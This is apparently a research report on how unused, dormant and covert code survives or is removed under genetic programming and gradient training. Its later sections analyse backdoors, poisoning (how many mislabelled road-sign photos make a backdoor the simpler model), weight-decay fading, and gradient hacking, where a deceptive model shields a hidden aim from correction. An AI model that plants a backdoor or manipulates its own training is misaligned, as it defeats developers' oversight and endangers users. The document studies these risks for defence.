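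Here the trait is program size. Let l be a program's size and f its fitness, and write l̄ and f̄ for the population averages. If the system selects parents in proportion to fitness, each program supplies on average f/f̄ times its equal share of the parents. The average size of the parents is then the average of l × f, divided by f̄. Subtracting the current average l̄ gives the expected change:

change in average size = Cov(l, f)/f̄.

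Cov(l, f), the covariance of size and fitness, is the average of l × f minus the product of their averages, l̄ × f̄. It is positive when larger programs tend to score better. Swapping subtrees doesn't change the average size, so the same formula gives the expected change from one generation to the next.

Now suppose that selection uses the penalised fitness f − c × l. The average size should stay the same if the covariance of l with this new quantity is zero:

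Cov(l, f) − c × Var(l) = 0, so c = Cov(l, f)/Var(l).

Var(l) is the variance of program size, and c is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. The penalty therefore removes exactly the fitness advantage that goes with larger size.

| Size | Fitness | Fitness after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
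| 50 | 0.7 | 0.10 |

The average size is 30 nodes, the covariance is 2.4 and the variance is 200, so c = 2.4/200 = 0.012. The penalty lowers the average size of the selected parents from 34.8 nodes to 30 and makes the 20-node program the most likely parent, even though two others have higher scores.

The optimisation software HeuristicLab includes a more general version, in which the penalty grows with a chosen power k of the size. It calculates Cov(f, l) and Cov(l, lᵏ). With the default k = 1, Cov(l, lᵏ) is the variance of l. Poli and McPhee controlled the average size tightly in their experiments, even with targets that made programs grow in some phases of a run and shrink in others.

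But controlling the average size doesn't determine how many nodes are useful. A population that averages 30 nodes could have 25 useful nodes per program or 5. When size and fitness are unrelated, c is zero. When smaller programs score better, c is negative and the "penalty" rewards size. In many late generations of Langdon's long runs, every tree had a perfect score, so the covariance was zero. This method would put no pressure on the hundreds of thousands of idle nodes in those trees, whereas a lexicographic preference for smaller trees would act on every comparison.

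*Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* adapts the method to reduce overfitting, on the assumption that controlling program length can do this. It detects overfitting from the correlation, across the whole population, between fitness on the training set and fitness on a separate validation set. The validation set could also help with dormant parts, since a branch that does nothing on the training inputs may act on some validation inputs. It does not help if the branch responds only to inputs missing from both sets.

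### How much unused code a penalty leaves

Nordin and Banzhaf added a linear penalty to their formula for effective fitness, which becomes

fe = f − P × Ca − pc × f × (Ce/Ca) × pd.

Ca is again the total length of the program and Ce its active length, pc is the probability of crossover, and pd is the probability that a cut in active code does harm. Adding introns increases the size penalty and reduces the loss from crossover. At the best length, one more intron costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative with respect to Ca to zero gives

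Ca = √(pc × f × Ce × pd / P).

The figures below are calculated from this published equation with f = 1, pc = 0.9, pd = 0.8 and an active length of 20. They are not experimental results.

| Penalty P | Best total length | Share of introns | Fitness lost to the size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 379 | 95% | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 120 | 83% | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 47% | 0.38 |
| 0.036 | 20 | 0% | 0.72 |

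With P = 0.001, growth stops at 120 units, but five sixths of the program is still introns. Because of the square root, halving the best length takes four times the penalty. The introns vanish only when P reaches 0.036, where size alone costs the program 0.72 of its fitness of 1. (The equation takes the crossover loss from f. If selection uses the penalised fitness, the loss should apply to f − P × Ca instead, but this adds only a term that doesn't depend on Ca, so the best length is the same.)

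A penalty that heavy also changes which active code is worth keeping. For example, a cruder program with ten active units and a fitness of 0.7 before the penalty would have 0.34 after it, compared with 0.28 for the full program of 20 units. Neither program has introns, so crossover ruins the same fraction of each one's copies, and the cruder program ends up with about a fifth more intact copies.

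In a run by Nordin and Banzhaf, a constant penalty, which they call moderate, removed the introns completely after some generations, but the population never converged to an optimal solution. They expected a smaller penalty to stop the exponential growth and bring the total length closer to the active length, which agrees with the calculation. They did not publish the value of P, so the run supports the calculation's qualitative result but can't be used to check its numbers.

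A tight limit on program size caused similar trouble. Once a program reaches the limit, it can reduce the share of active code only by shortening that code. This sometimes made the search converge faster, but it often stopped the population from reaching an optimal solution.

Inert and dormant code both count as padding here, so a penalty strong enough to remove one should also remove the other. A covert part stays as long as its contribution to the score outweighs the length penalty and the risk of disruption by crossover.

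### When removing neutral code blocks the search

Even a size penalty that never accepts a lower score for a smaller program can prevent evolution from finding the best program. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial problem called +c-Majority. In this problem, a program is a tree whose leaves are positive or negative copies of n variables, and its score depends only on the number of each kind of leaf. A variable earns one point if it has at least c more positive leaves than negative ones.

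The search keeps a single tree and inserts, deletes or substitutes one leaf at a time. It rejects the new tree if it scores lower than the current one. With lexicographic size control, it also rejects a new tree that has the same score but is larger.

With ten variables and c = 2, a perfect tree needs at least 20 leaves, two for each variable. If a tree has no leaves for some variable, adding one positive leaf earns no point. Without size control, the tree can keep that leaf until a second one is added and earns the point. With size control, the search rejects the first leaf, because it accepts an insertion only when the insertion earns a point. There are only ten points to earn, so the tree can gain at most ten leaves, and a tree that starts with fewer than ten never reaches 20.

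In general, for any c above 1 and any starting tree with fewer than n leaves, this search provably never finds the optimum. It could succeed if it were allowed to insert c leaves at once, but the chance of jumping the gap this way is only on the order of 1 in nᶜ. Without size control, the same search solved the problem efficiently in experiments.

The idle leaf resembles the inactive node in Kocherovsky and Banzhaf's example, which did nothing in the current program but was one mutation away from being useful. A tie-break on size discards both the idle leaf and an unwanted dormant branch because the score doesn't depend on either.

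Kötzing and colleagues also found that the search fails without size control on a problem called 2/3-SuperMajority. In this problem, a variable scores only if at least two thirds of its leaves are positive, and larger majorities score more. Without size control, the tree keeps growing because extra positive leaves for the successful variables raise the score. The other variables collect so many leaves of both signs that a two-thirds majority becomes less and less likely, and with high probability a constant fraction of the variables never score. With size control, the search removes the non-functional negative leaves and very probably gets every variable to score.

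Size control does not always stop the search from solving +c-Majority either. The search also succeeds if it can join two whole trees and then prune the result, because the second tree adds several leaves at once. The harm comes from combining a strict tie-break with changes too small to cross a region where fitness stays the same.

### Deleting code after the run

Once evolution has finished, there is no more crossover for spare code to protect against, so some researchers prune the final program instead of penalising size along the way. Spector and Helmuth (2014) did this in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, using programs in Push, a language designed for GP. Essentially the only syntax rule in Push is that parentheses must balance, so deleting almost anything leaves a valid program.

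The procedure was meant to make programs easier to read and maintain. In four steps out of five, it deletes one or two random pieces of the program, and in the fifth it removes parentheses. After each step, it runs the shorter program on the training cases and keeps the change only if the error on every case stays the same. It reliably shortened correct programs on four quite different problems.

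Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, then tested whether the shorter programs also worked better on new inputs. They started with about 900 evolved programs that passed every training case on 24 problems from introductory programming courses. They ran five versions of the simplification procedure on each program, with 100 trials per version and 10,000 steps per trial. All but the original version worked on the linear list of instructions from which the system builds the program. These versions switched instructions off, and some could also switch them back on or replace them with an instruction that does nothing.

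On most problems, the programs shrank to half their original size or less. The next table counts trials by whether the program passed all the unseen tests before and after simplification.

| Before simplification | Failed afterwards | Passed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Passed | 3,735 | 289,265 |

After simplification, the share of programs that passed rose from 65% to 76%. Simplification repaired the program in about 34% of the trials that began with a failing one, and broke it in about 1.3% of those that began with a passing one. These totals give most weight to the easier problems, some of which supplied 100 programs, while other problems supplied only one or two. But generalisation improved or stayed the same on every problem except one.

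The repairs are direct evidence that deletion can remove dormant parts. A simplified program still gives the right answer on every training case, so if it now passes unseen tests that it used to fail, the procedure must have removed a part that had no effect in training but changed the output on those tests.

The one exception was the Double Letters problem, which had only six programs. Simplification did not harm five of them. The sixth passed the unseen tests before simplification, but only 37 of its 100 simplified versions did so under the original procedure, and 45 of 100 under the basic version that switches instructions off. All these versions agreed on the training cases, so whether the program kept the code it needed depended on which random deletions the procedure tried.

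Failing programs that shrank below a size of about 25 after simplification were much more likely to start passing than those that stayed large, most of which continued to fail. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that the large ones contain many ad hoc pieces, each fitted to individual training cases. Such pieces resemble the lines in Nordin and Banzhaf's list of answers. The procedure cannot delete them without causing a training error, and it would keep a covert part for the same reason.

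The original procedure produced the shortest programs on average but ranked last of the five procedures for generalisation, although the differences between the five were not statistically significant.

The deletion test can also err in the other direction, by counting an instruction as necessary when the program never runs it. A Push program can use the number of instructions waiting to run as a numerical constant. Deleting one changes the constant, but any other instruction in its place would work just as well. For this reason, some versions of the procedure could swap in an instruction that does nothing.

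PushGP, the system that evolved these programs, doesn't share the general tendency of tree-based systems to produce ever-larger programs, but its programs were still much longer than they needed to be. The pruning method should transfer most easily to other systems that allow deleting a single instruction without breaking the whole program. Tree-based programs with non-numeric functions are harder to prune this way.

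### Exact and tested simplification

Many earlier systems simplified programs with algebraic rules, such as replacing x − x with 0 and y + 0 with y. These rules preserve a program's output on every possible input, so, as Helmuth and colleagues point out, they cannot affect how it generalises.

Algebraic simplification can therefore never remove a dormant part, because a dormant part by definition changes the output on some input. For example, simplification can shorten 0 + 0 to 0 in "if x < 4, return x × x; otherwise return 0 + 0", but the remaining eight nodes still return 0 when x is 4. Exact rules can remove inert code around a dormant branch and shorten the branch itself, but they preserve its behaviour.

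Deletion tested on the training cases can remove more code because it allows the program's output to change on all other inputs. This also makes it unsafe for code that handles rare cases. Suppose a program identifies leap years, and its training cases are the years 1901 to 2099. A leap year must be divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The only training year divisible by 100 is 2000, which is also divisible by 400, so the exception never changes an answer. The procedure can delete the exception without adding any training error, and the program will then wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year.

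This test cannot distinguish the exception for centuries from a backdoor. Deleting code improved generalisation in Helmuth and colleagues' experiments because dormant code in those programs was more often harmful than useful. That is plausible for code that evolution left behind by accident, but it may not hold for programs in which someone deliberately provided for rare events.

More recent methods loosen the test further. The simplification method in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* works during evolution and groups expressions whose predictions nearly agree, so that a simpler one can replace a more complicated one. It produced simpler and more accurate models. Because it allows small differences, it can remove branches that have almost no effect because of their fitted constants, which an exact tie-break would keep. But it compares predictions only on the available data, so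 it can treat two expressions as equivalent when they differ greatly on some other input.

### Smaller programs and unseen inputs

Penalising size during evolution has worked less consistently than pruning afterwards. Sambo (2021), in *Evolving simple and accurate symbolic regression models via asynchronous parallel computing*, compared ordinary genetic programming, genetic programming with bloat control, and a parallel system that measures complexity by evaluation time. Bloat control produced simpler formulas than the parallel system, but they were less accurate on test data. These results raised doubts about whether bloat control is worthwhile overall.

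Evaluation time is also a different kind of simplicity from program length. If a system runs only the branch it needs, a branch that never runs in training adds nothing to evaluation time, so a preference for faster programs would not remove it, however long it was.

The case for small trees in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* rests on a proven upper limit on the gap between a formula's average error on new inputs and its error in training. Apart from a term for the chosen level of confidence, the limit has two parts:

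- One is proportional to √(s/m), where s is the maximum number of nodes and m is the number of training cases. It reflects the freedom to fit constants, and it is larger when the output is very sensitive to them.
- The other is proportional to √(log N/m), where N is the number of tree structures that fit within the limits on size and depth. It reflects the freedom to choose a structure.

The number of possible structures, N, grows exponentially with the size limit s, so log N grows roughly in proportion to s. Cutting the size limit to a quarter therefore roughly halves both parts, as does collecting four times as many training cases. The proof covers the worst case over all formulas within the limits, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

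This guarantee offers little protection against rare triggers. It bounds the average error and assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training cases. The proof scales the error on any single input to at most 1. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, failing on every such input adds at most 0.000001 to the average error. Even a very small and thoroughly tested program could therefore satisfy the bound and still contain the branch that the trigger activates.

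## How gradient training differs from evolving programs

Gradient descent has no random mutation, population or crossover, so a result about unused code in genetic programming carries over to neural networks only if it doesn't depend on those features. The two methods do match on average in one simple case, which helps show how they differ.

### When selection follows the gradient

When a program is just a list of numbers, like the weights of a network, evolution can change each number, on average, in proportion to the slope of fitness, much as gradient descent does. In a simple model, each step copies the program, adds a small random mutation m to one number in the copy, and keeps either the copy or the original. The chance of keeping the copy is ½ + k × (gain in fitness), where k is the strength of selection. For a tiny mutation, the gain is m × g, where g is the slope of fitness with respect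 to that number. Mutations up and down are equally likely, so the ½ contributes nothing on average. The rest moves the number by an average of k × σ² × g, where σ² is the average squared size of a mutation.

For example, let the slope be 3 and k be 1, and let every mutation be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The upward mutation survives 80% of the time and the downward one 20% of the time, so the average move is ½ × 0.8 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03.

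The match holds only if the fitness function stays fixed, the genome is a fixed number of continuous values, and mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. The population must also be no larger than one parent and its immediate offspring, with no exchange of code. Larger populations and code exchange are allowed if the population eventually mixes completely, because each tiny mutation then spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness. Tree GP violates most of these conditions. Its programs vary in length, its mutations are discrete changes rather than tiny ones, and crossover produces most of the children.

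*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) proves a similar result for an algorithm that tries N random changes of limited size and keeps the best. As N grows, the best change approaches the gradient step. In a network with more than 100 weights, a random change has no realistic chance of coming within 30 degrees of the gradient, so no practical N is large enough to get close. Yet the algorithm trained a digit-reading network of 9,854 weights to over 60% accuracy in 800 steps, with only 20 random changes per step. The likely reason is that the steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient training, also vary in direction because they use random batches of data. With batches of four images, the steps from different batches were most often about 80 degrees apart, so many directions must be good enough.

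These results describe the average step, which hides a difference in how idle weights move. An idle weight has zero slope, so its average move is zero under both methods. But under selection half of its mutations survive, so it wanders, while under plain gradient descent it doesn't move at all. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) derives SGD and several related methods from the theory of asexual evolution, but these methods need added random noise, representing genetic drift, to count as faithful simulations. If the variation within the simulated population stays constant, this noise is, to a first approximation, equally strong in every direction, including those of the idle weights.

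### Dormant weights stay as they were

In genetic programming, mutation gradually degrades dormant code because no training case penalises the changes. A backdoor written into an evolved program would tend to decay if evolution continued long enough without the trigger.

Gradient descent causes no such wear. Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose one unit in the road-sign network adds up the evidence for a yellow square and subtracts 0.5. On an ordinary photograph the evidence is 0, so the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. A slight change in any of the unit's weights leaves the sum negative, so the loss stays the same, the slope is zero, and training on ordinary photographs alone would never alter the unit. Starlight (2026) uses the same property in *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*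 to argue that training mostly reinforces the circuits that a prompt activates. Weight decay, where it is used, still shrinks idle weights.

Some idle parts do receive a nonzero gradient. Suppose a network's output includes the term a × b × x, with a = 0 and b = 2. Deleting the term would change nothing, but raising a slightly would change the output, so if the network still makes errors, gradient descent can start using the term. If a and b are both 0, changing either one alone has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the term stays idle even if it would be useful. A mutation that changed both at once could activate it.

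### One network of fixed size

In GP, x × x can displace the ten-node IF program in a single generation if the population contains both. A training run usually has one network, which must move between designs through many small changes. If every route from a design with a hidden part to a simpler one passes through worse scores, training may not reach the simpler one. Spare weights may help. Kucharavy and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks with many more weights than they need have smoother losses and better-connected minima.

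Having no population also rules out most hitchhiking, in which a useless or harmful change survives because it is inherited with a useful one. If a mutation improves one part of a program by 5 points and damages another by 2, selection can only accept or reject the whole child, and will probably accept it. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, so it can keep the improvement and reverse the damage.

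The number of weights is normally fixed before training begins, so a network can't bloat. Removal bias, crossover bias and the drift towards longer programs therefore don't apply, and a penalty on program length would have no effect. Only the share of weights that do something can change. But a network can start with far more weights than its task requires, which leaves plenty of room for unused parts.

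### Circuits that share weights

Crossover can remove a whole subtree from a program tree. A circuit in a neural network is rarely as easy to separate from the rest, because networks often represent more features than they have units, which is called *superposition*.

Suppose a network passes three features of a road sign (a red rim, a white bar and a yellow square) through only two units. Each feature sets the two units to its own pattern:

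| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red rim | 1 | 0 |
| White bar | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Yellow square | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The patterns can be drawn as arrows pointing 120 degrees apart. To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two units' values by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. If only the red rim is present, its detector gets 1 and the other two get −0.5, which they turn into 0. This works perfectly for one feature at a time. When two features appear together, each of their detectors gets only 0.5, so superposition suits features that rarely appear together.

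Deleting a unit is a poor way to remove a feature from this network. Deleting the first unit removes the red rim, but the white bar and the yellow square each still reach their own detectors at 0.75. No single deletion removes the yellow square without affecting the other two features.

Sharing also means that training can still change a dormant feature indirectly. Suppose a later weight multiplies the first unit's output, and training on ordinary signs raises that weight from 1.0 to 1.2 because this helps with red rims. The signal that a yellow square sends through the weight then changes from −0.5 to −0.6, although no yellow square appeared in training. Such side effects could weaken or strengthen a backdoor. They are more like GP's random wear than a pressure for removal, and a circuit with its own weights would not be affected.

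### No reward for padding

Padding protects a genetic program from a single crossover cut but, as Soule and Heckendorn explained, not from mutation at a fixed rate per node. The noise in gradient descent resembles that kind of mutation. Each batch of examples gives slightly different gradients, and these differences disturb all the active weights at once, so idle weights do not protect active ones.

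Near a minimum, randomly disturbing one weight raises the loss by about ½ × c × s, where c is the curvature (how sharply the loss bends) and s is the average squared size of the disturbance. If 20 active weights each have a curvature of 1 and s is 0.01, disturbing them all raises the loss by about 20 × ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.1. Idle weights have no curvature, so the increase is the same whether the network has 20 of them or 2,000.

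Padding would help if the disturbance had a fixed total size shared across all the weights. A total of 0.4 spread over 40 weights would again raise the loss by 0.1, but spread over 200 weights it would raise the loss by only 0.02. Batch noise has no such fixed total, and a single network does not compete with others to reproduce.

The claim that gradient training does not reward padding is an inference from how the two methods update their programs, not an experimental result. If it is right, networks lack one of the main obstacles to removing unused code in GP, because a simplicity pressure on unused weights would not have to outweigh a protective benefit. The other half of Nordin and Banzhaf's formula, the advantage of short active code, has a rough counterpart in networks, since noise does less harm to a network that depends on fewer sensitive weights.

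### Flat minima and dropout

A minimum is *flat* if fairly large changes to the weights raise the loss only a little. According to the flat minima hypothesis, batch noise drives SGD out of sharp minima and into flat ones, and networks in flat minima work better on new data. The original argument was based on description length, because weights that tolerate errors need fewer digits to write down. The evidence on generalisation is mixed, and there are known counterexamples.

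Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flatness instead reflects redundancy, as in evolutionary theory, where a flat fitness peak means tolerance to mutation. For example, if four weights each supply a quarter of a signal, independent disturbances partly cancel out, and the average squared error is a quarter of what it would be if one weight supplied the whole signal. The extra weights protect the network in this case only because each one contributes to the signal.

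They tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. One wide network used batches of 4 images and *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Two others, one wide and one narrow, used batches of 128 and no dropout. The first network ended up in a flatter minimum and coped better with corrupted images. But it was no better at handling two kinds of digit left out of its training, and did not learn them faster.

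The experiment fits the redundancy account but can't isolate the effect of flatness. Dropout trains a network to tolerate missing signals, which could directly explain its resistance to corrupted images. Learning kinds of digits it has never seen is also a harder test than the usual one, which uses new examples of familiar kinds.

Dropout favours backups. If each unit has a 25% chance of being switched off, a job that depends on one unit fails in a quarter of the training steps, while a job that either of two units can do alone fails in a sixteenth. Idle units bring no such benefit, because their presence does not make the working units less likely to be switched off. After training, when dropout is no longer applied, deleting either backup might have no visible effect, so a working backup could look like an unused part in a deletion test.

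Evolution can also favour robustness. Grimmer recounts an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001) with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and mutate. At high mutation rates, selection favoured robustness to mutation over peak fitness, an effect called "survival of the flattest". For example, suppose program A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as program B, but mutations ruin 60% of A's copies and only 20% of B's. B then produces more working copies than A, 0.8 for every 0.6.

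| Share of copies with a mutation | Intact copies of A | Intact copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A wins when mutations are rare because it is faster, but B wins when every copy has a mutation. The calculation works like effective fitness, except that B doesn't have to contain idle code.

In networks, these pressures act on parts that affect the training loss. The training loss is already flat with respect to a dormant part's weights, so the preference for flatness does not favour removing it. A covert part is in use, so it could acquire backups under dropout as a non-covert circuit would.

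### Protection on purpose

So far, robustness has been a by-product of noise. In *gradient hacking*, a model, or part of one, would deliberately influence how training changes it. Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, imagines a model that pursues its own aim and behaves well in training only to avoid correction. Such a model could check whether its aim was intact and fail badly if it was not. Gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight while holding the rest fixed. According to this argument, training would leave the aim alone because any change to it would trigger the failure and raise the loss.

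The failure never has to happen. In this report's terms, the aim belongs to a covert part, and the routine that would cause the failure is a dormant part that protects the covert part.

Hubinger's main worry was that a deceptive model could evade inspection if developers only had the resources to examine its workings once, after training. A model with this information could steer training towards a version of itself with the same bad behaviour built in as a fixed habit, leaving no deceptive reasoning to find. Hubinger's remedy is to inspect the model throughout training.

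Beren Millidge argues in Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) that the trap would not work. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so a sharp rise in loss a short distance away does not stop it from moving in that direction. It will trigger the trap, and the resulting loss will then produce slopes that weaken everything responsible: the check, its inputs, its connections to the rest of the network and the parts it disrupts. A hidden part also can't protect itself by lowering the loss at other times, because plain gradient descent doesn't take past or future loss into account.

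A two-number example shows both the argument and a weakness in it. Suppose o is the model's aim, c is the strength of the check, and the loss is (o − 3)² + c × o². The training examples favour an aim of 3, while the check penalises any departure from 0. Training starts at o = 0 and c = 99. The penalty has no slope at o = 0, so the first step moves o towards 3 however strong the check is. But o soon settles near 0.03, where the two terms balance. The slope with respect to c is then o², which is 0.0009. With a step size of 0.001, gradient descent would need roughly 37 million steps to remove the check.

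Millidge grants that a gradient hacker might last for a whole training run in a region where the loss has very uneven or very slight curvature, though better optimisers would remove it sooner. Practical shortcuts could also leave openings. Many systems cap the size of each update, so a part with very large weights might take a long time to change. Averaging over a batch might let harm on some examples cancel against gains on others. Some networks contain connections that gradients do not pass through. Millidge thinks developers could spot most of these openings without understanding the network in detail, but that cancellation within a batch would be hard to detect.

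On this view, hidden parts can survive more easily under genetic algorithms because these algorithms accept any change that helps overall. A hidden part could cause some harm and still be kept if it came with a larger improvement elsewhere.

The discussion under Hubinger's essay includes a reply to the claim that gradients would dismantle the check. Suppose the model has two separate checks, each able to ruin its answers. If both go off, disabling one leaves the loss as bad as before, so the slopes for both are close to zero. This resembles inviable code in GP, where no replacement changes the output. A critic answered that each check must pass through intermediate values between "intact" and "altered", where the slopes would lead training to weaken it. A defender of the argument replied that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a check could be designed to skip those values.

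The defender did not expect such a device to arise by chance, but claimed that a very capable model might build one. That would require far more control over its own weights than anyone in the exchange had demonstrated. In an informal test from the same discussion, a researcher trained a network to misread one handwritten digit as another while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. Further training on correct labels still corrected the error, though the researcher had not tried very hard to prevent this. A group discussion summarised in EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* produced no good hand-built example and no proof that one is impossible. Millidge also tried to build one and failed.

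These failures count against simple versions of the trap. They are weaker evidence about a hidden aim that is closely entangled with a model's general ability, because removing such an aim would directly worsen the training score, so no trap would be needed to preserve it.

Millidge's argument also assumes that the model can't influence its training examples, but in reinforcement learning it can, because its own outputs are scored and used to update it. Starlight discusses the hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus strengthened its good values by voicing them in answers that training then rewarded, but doubts that the model generally did so on purpose. Some models reason about their own training, which makes deliberate influence more plausible in reinforcement learning.

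### Selfish genes and recombination

In biology, some parts prosper at the expense of the whole. Each of a parent's two copies of a gene normally has a 50% chance of entering any given sperm or egg. Some genes have a higher chance, which biologists call *meiotic drive*. In mice, a block of genes known as the t haplotype in effect poisons sperm that lack it, while sperm that carry it are immune. The block spreads even though it makes the mice less fit.

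This works only if the poison and the antidote are inherited together. Recombination, the exchange of stretches between paired chromosomes, would tend to separate them, but in the t haplotype a reversed segment of chromosome prevents this. Most genes lack this protection and are inherited alongside different genes from one generation to the next, so on the whole they spread best by contributing to a healthy organism.

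The most important difference is probably that gradient descent has no counterpart to recombination. A network does not contain paired copies of its circuits competing for places in the next generation, so literal meiotic drive can't occur. But nothing reshuffles the circuits either, so two that support each other can stay together for the whole training run, as the poison and the antidote do.

Dropout comes closest to filling the gap. It switches off different units at each training step, so a hidden mechanism can't rely on all its parts being present at once. But dropout also encourages redundancy, so a hidden mechanism that survived it might be harder to disable afterwards.

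## What simplicity pressures do to unused weights, in theory

Plain gradient descent does not change an unused weight, so if training removes the unused parts of a network, some other pressure must change their weights or rule those parts out. The candidates are a preference for short descriptions, weight decay, the larger number of weight settings that produce simple behaviour, and limits on what a network can represent. On clean data, most of these affect inert and dormant parts in the same way. If the data contain poisoned examples, a preference for simplicity can favour a backdoor.

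### The cost of a backdoor in bits

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, adapt the two-part code behind minimum description length (MDL) to neural networks. If the model gives an example's label a probability p, the label takes log₂(1/p) bits. A label with a probability of ½ takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1% takes about 6.6 bits, and a near certainty takes almost none. The total is

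bits for the model + the sum of log₂(1/p) over all examples.

Suppose a backdoor adds K = 1,000 bits to the description of the road-sign network. It doesn't change the network's probabilities on ordinary photographs, so it saves no bits there, and the total is 1,000 bits shorter without it. An inert part of the same length would also make the total 1,000 bits longer.

Now an attacker adds photographs of signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit 80". A network without the backdoor might give that label a probability of 1%, while a network with the backdoor gives it nearly 100%.

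| Poisoned examples | Extra bits without the backdoor | Extra bits with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 664 | 1,000 |
| 151 | 1,003 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,644 | 1,000 |

MDL favours the backdoor once the dataset contains more than about 150 poisoned examples, because one rule about yellow squares is then shorter than a list of corrections. The number of clean photographs doesn't matter, since they take the same number of bits to encode with or without the backdoor. If the poisoned examples later disappear from the data, MDL favours the model without the backdoor.

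K could grow with the dataset, because more data justify specifying the weights more precisely. But rounding a weight that acts only on triggered inputs harms performance only on the poisoned examples, so the useful precision depends on how many of those there are. It grows logarithmically with that number, so going from 100 to 10,000 poisoned examples adds only about 3.3 bits per weight. Weights that stop the detector from firing on ordinary photographs may need more precision as the clean data grow, but that growth is also logarithmic.

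As with parsimony pressure, a covert part goes only if some other design gives a better total.

These sums rank finished networks by description length, which gradient descent does not compute. They show which network an ideal MDL learner would choose, but training may produce a different one.

### Weight decay on an idle weight

Weight decay is a pressure that many training runs do apply. In AdamW, a common training method for language models, each step multiplies a weight that has no gradient by

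1 − learning rate × decay.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997.

| Steps | Share of the weight remaining |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 23,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 5% |

Past updates fade in the same way. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the weights as a moving average of past updates. With the settings above, this average reaches back roughly 33,000 steps. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) applies this calculation to large training runs. In the language model OLMo-7B, the direct contribution of updates from the first 40% of training shrinks to about zero by the end. The same holds for the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's training, assuming a weight decay of 0.1.

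Inert and dormant weights shrink at the same rate, but a backdoor can stop working well before its weights vanish. The yellow-square detector subtracts a constant 0.5 from its evidence, which might start at 1 for a yellow square. Many training runs exempt such constants from decay. If the constant stays at 0.5, the detector's output reaches zero after about 23,000 steps, when the evidence has also fallen to 0.5. The backdoor then no longer works, although its weights are still half their original size.

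If decay shrinks the constant too, the output only halves, and the backdoor still works if that output outweighs the correct reading of the sign. Suppose the backdoor pushes towards "80" with a strength of 10 and the correct reading pushes the other way with a strength of 4. The backdoor stays stronger for about 30,500 steps. An attacker who doubles its initial strength gains only another 23,000 steps. If the signal passes through two decaying weights in a row, it fades twice as fast.

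*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* also reports an experiment in which a small language model was trained on the answers to benchmark questions, and training then continued with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget the answers faster. Forgetting was always faster than the calculated shrinkage, and it happened even without weight decay, so the ordinary updates must also have been overwriting the answers. Those updates would do much less to overwrite a dormant circuit with its own weights, so this experiment probably overstates how fast a well-separated backdoor would fade.

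### Where the decay calculation breaks down

Weight decay usually applies the same rate to every weight, useful or not. Useful weights persist only because the gradient restores what decay removes. *Learning to Forget* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation by giving each weight its own decay rate.

For example, suppose the loss is ½ × c × (w − 1)², where c measures how much the loss depends on the weight w. Under plain gradient descent with a decay of 0.1, w settles at c/(c + 0.1). That is 0.91 when c is 1, 0.09 when c is 0.01, and 0 when the weight is idle (c = 0). If a backdoor sends its signal through weights that ordinary signs also use, the gradients from those signs maintain the weights, so decay will not remove them. Nor will it remove the weights of a covert part.

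Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a group of signals to a fixed overall size. Suppose a triggered input produces the signals 3 and 4, which the layer rescales to 0.6 and 0.8. Halving both signals would leave the rescaled values unchanged. If ordinary training maintains the first signal and only the dormant second signal halves, the rescaled values become 0.83 and 0.55, so the dormant signal loses 31% of its effect instead of 50%.

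Learning rates usually fall during training, and weight decay slows with them. If the rate drops evenly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, an idle weight keeps 22% of its value, compared with 5% at a constant rate. A weight that went idle at the halfway point keeps 69%. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is often short and uses a low learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, an idle weight keeps 99.9% of its value after 1,000 steps.

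Adapter training freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, so weight decay shrinks only the added ones. Shrinking them towards zero moves the model back towards its original behaviour, including any backdoor.

AdamW can also move weights that look idle. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and each training example raises the score of the correct token and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Each example therefore very slightly lowers the score of a token that never appears in the new data. AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which turns a tiny but steady gradient into a full-sized step.

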